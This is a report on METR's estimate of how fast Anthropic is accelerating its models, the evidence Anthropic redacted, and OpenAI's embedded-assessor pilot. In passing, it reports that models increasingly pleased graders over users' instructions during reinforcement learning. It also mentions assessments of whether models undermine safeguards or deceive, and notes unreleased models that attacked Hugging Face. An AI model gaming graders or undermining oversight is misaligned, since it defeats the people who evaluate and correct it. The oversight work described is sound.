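*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The total was about six months' work for one person, at a company with more than 5,000 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access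 than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and which a program or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

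The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

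METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

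Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speedup in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, but both figures could be right. If half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work and half on running experiments, making the staff work 12 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster.

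In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with this interpretation.

METR's two questions did not cover how much Anthropic spends on safety, but the pace of progress affects what that spending can achieve. If capability research now covers in one year what used to take two, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. AI may also be speeding up safety research, which would make up for some of the lost time.

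### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

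The redactions matter because the published benchmark analysis is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR believes the true figure is about a factor of two, partly because of evidence the public can't check, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

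This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method that rivals could copy, but it also suits a company that was planning to sell shares to the public within weeks. Secrecy also isn't clearly safer, since immediate publication slows the race in Gan's model. Anthropic could show the full evidence to a second evaluator, who could confirm or dispute METR's interpretation without telling rivals how the methods work.

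METR was able to show how the public version of Anthropic's August risk report differed from the private one. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

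METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

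Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12, a month into METR's investigation. METR's finding supports his argument that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. Anthropic's own acceleration doesn't necessarily make his call hypocritical, because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown. The estimate also can't show whether Anthropic changed course after his essay, because it describes a year of progress and METR's investigation ended less than seven weeks after the essay appeared.

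### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman also promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations that will take part in a pilot.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with some unreleased models, training data and employees |
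| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it will analyze mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests missed | Saved versions of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning |

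The access is wider than testers usually get, but narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

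OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but judged that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. Restricting conversations seems a serious weakness, because an employee may know about an undocumented problem.

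OpenAI can ask for redactions in the assessors' reports. It can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This leaves a large gap in public knowledge, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

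To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI's rules include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon people can move between a company and its assessor. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts and must approve them, which gives the company some control over who investigates it. In September, OpenAI had asked that assessors give companies time to fix problems before making them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a company has neglected safety.

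### How independent are the assessors?

All of these groups need the labs' permission, and a lab can decline to invite a critic back. Some of them don't depend on the labs for money. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, and Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot. But METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It could therefore lose more than one assessment if it had a serious quarrel with a lab.

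METR's record suggests that it is willing to risk its relationship with a lab by criticizing it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and wording of a staff survey. The criticism didn't end the relationship, and three months later Anthropic gave METR the access it needed for the November assessment.

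Apollo Research isn't a complete outsider, because it has already worked with OpenAI on testing ways to stop models from scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions that this joint work also produced unwelcome results. One was that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favor whatever would please the grader over their users' instructions. Goodfire looks the least like an independent auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

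Transluce's final appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is one of the two who do not, and the committee has asked for delays before. The committee therefore has some independence, but OpenAI's assessors have no right to appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its Foundation.

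The assessors respond to these doubts mainly by being open about their limits. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it couldn't investigate. Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A long list of refusals would embarrass OpenAI and give readers reason to be careful, but it couldn't replace the missing evidence.

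OpenAI's pilot covers how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, so it won't directly show how the company divides its chips or staff. METR came closer to examining that division at Anthropic, where it saw data on training compute and headcount. An evaluator with similar access could check Anthropic's 6% estimate, or count how often safety teams ask for chips and don't get them.
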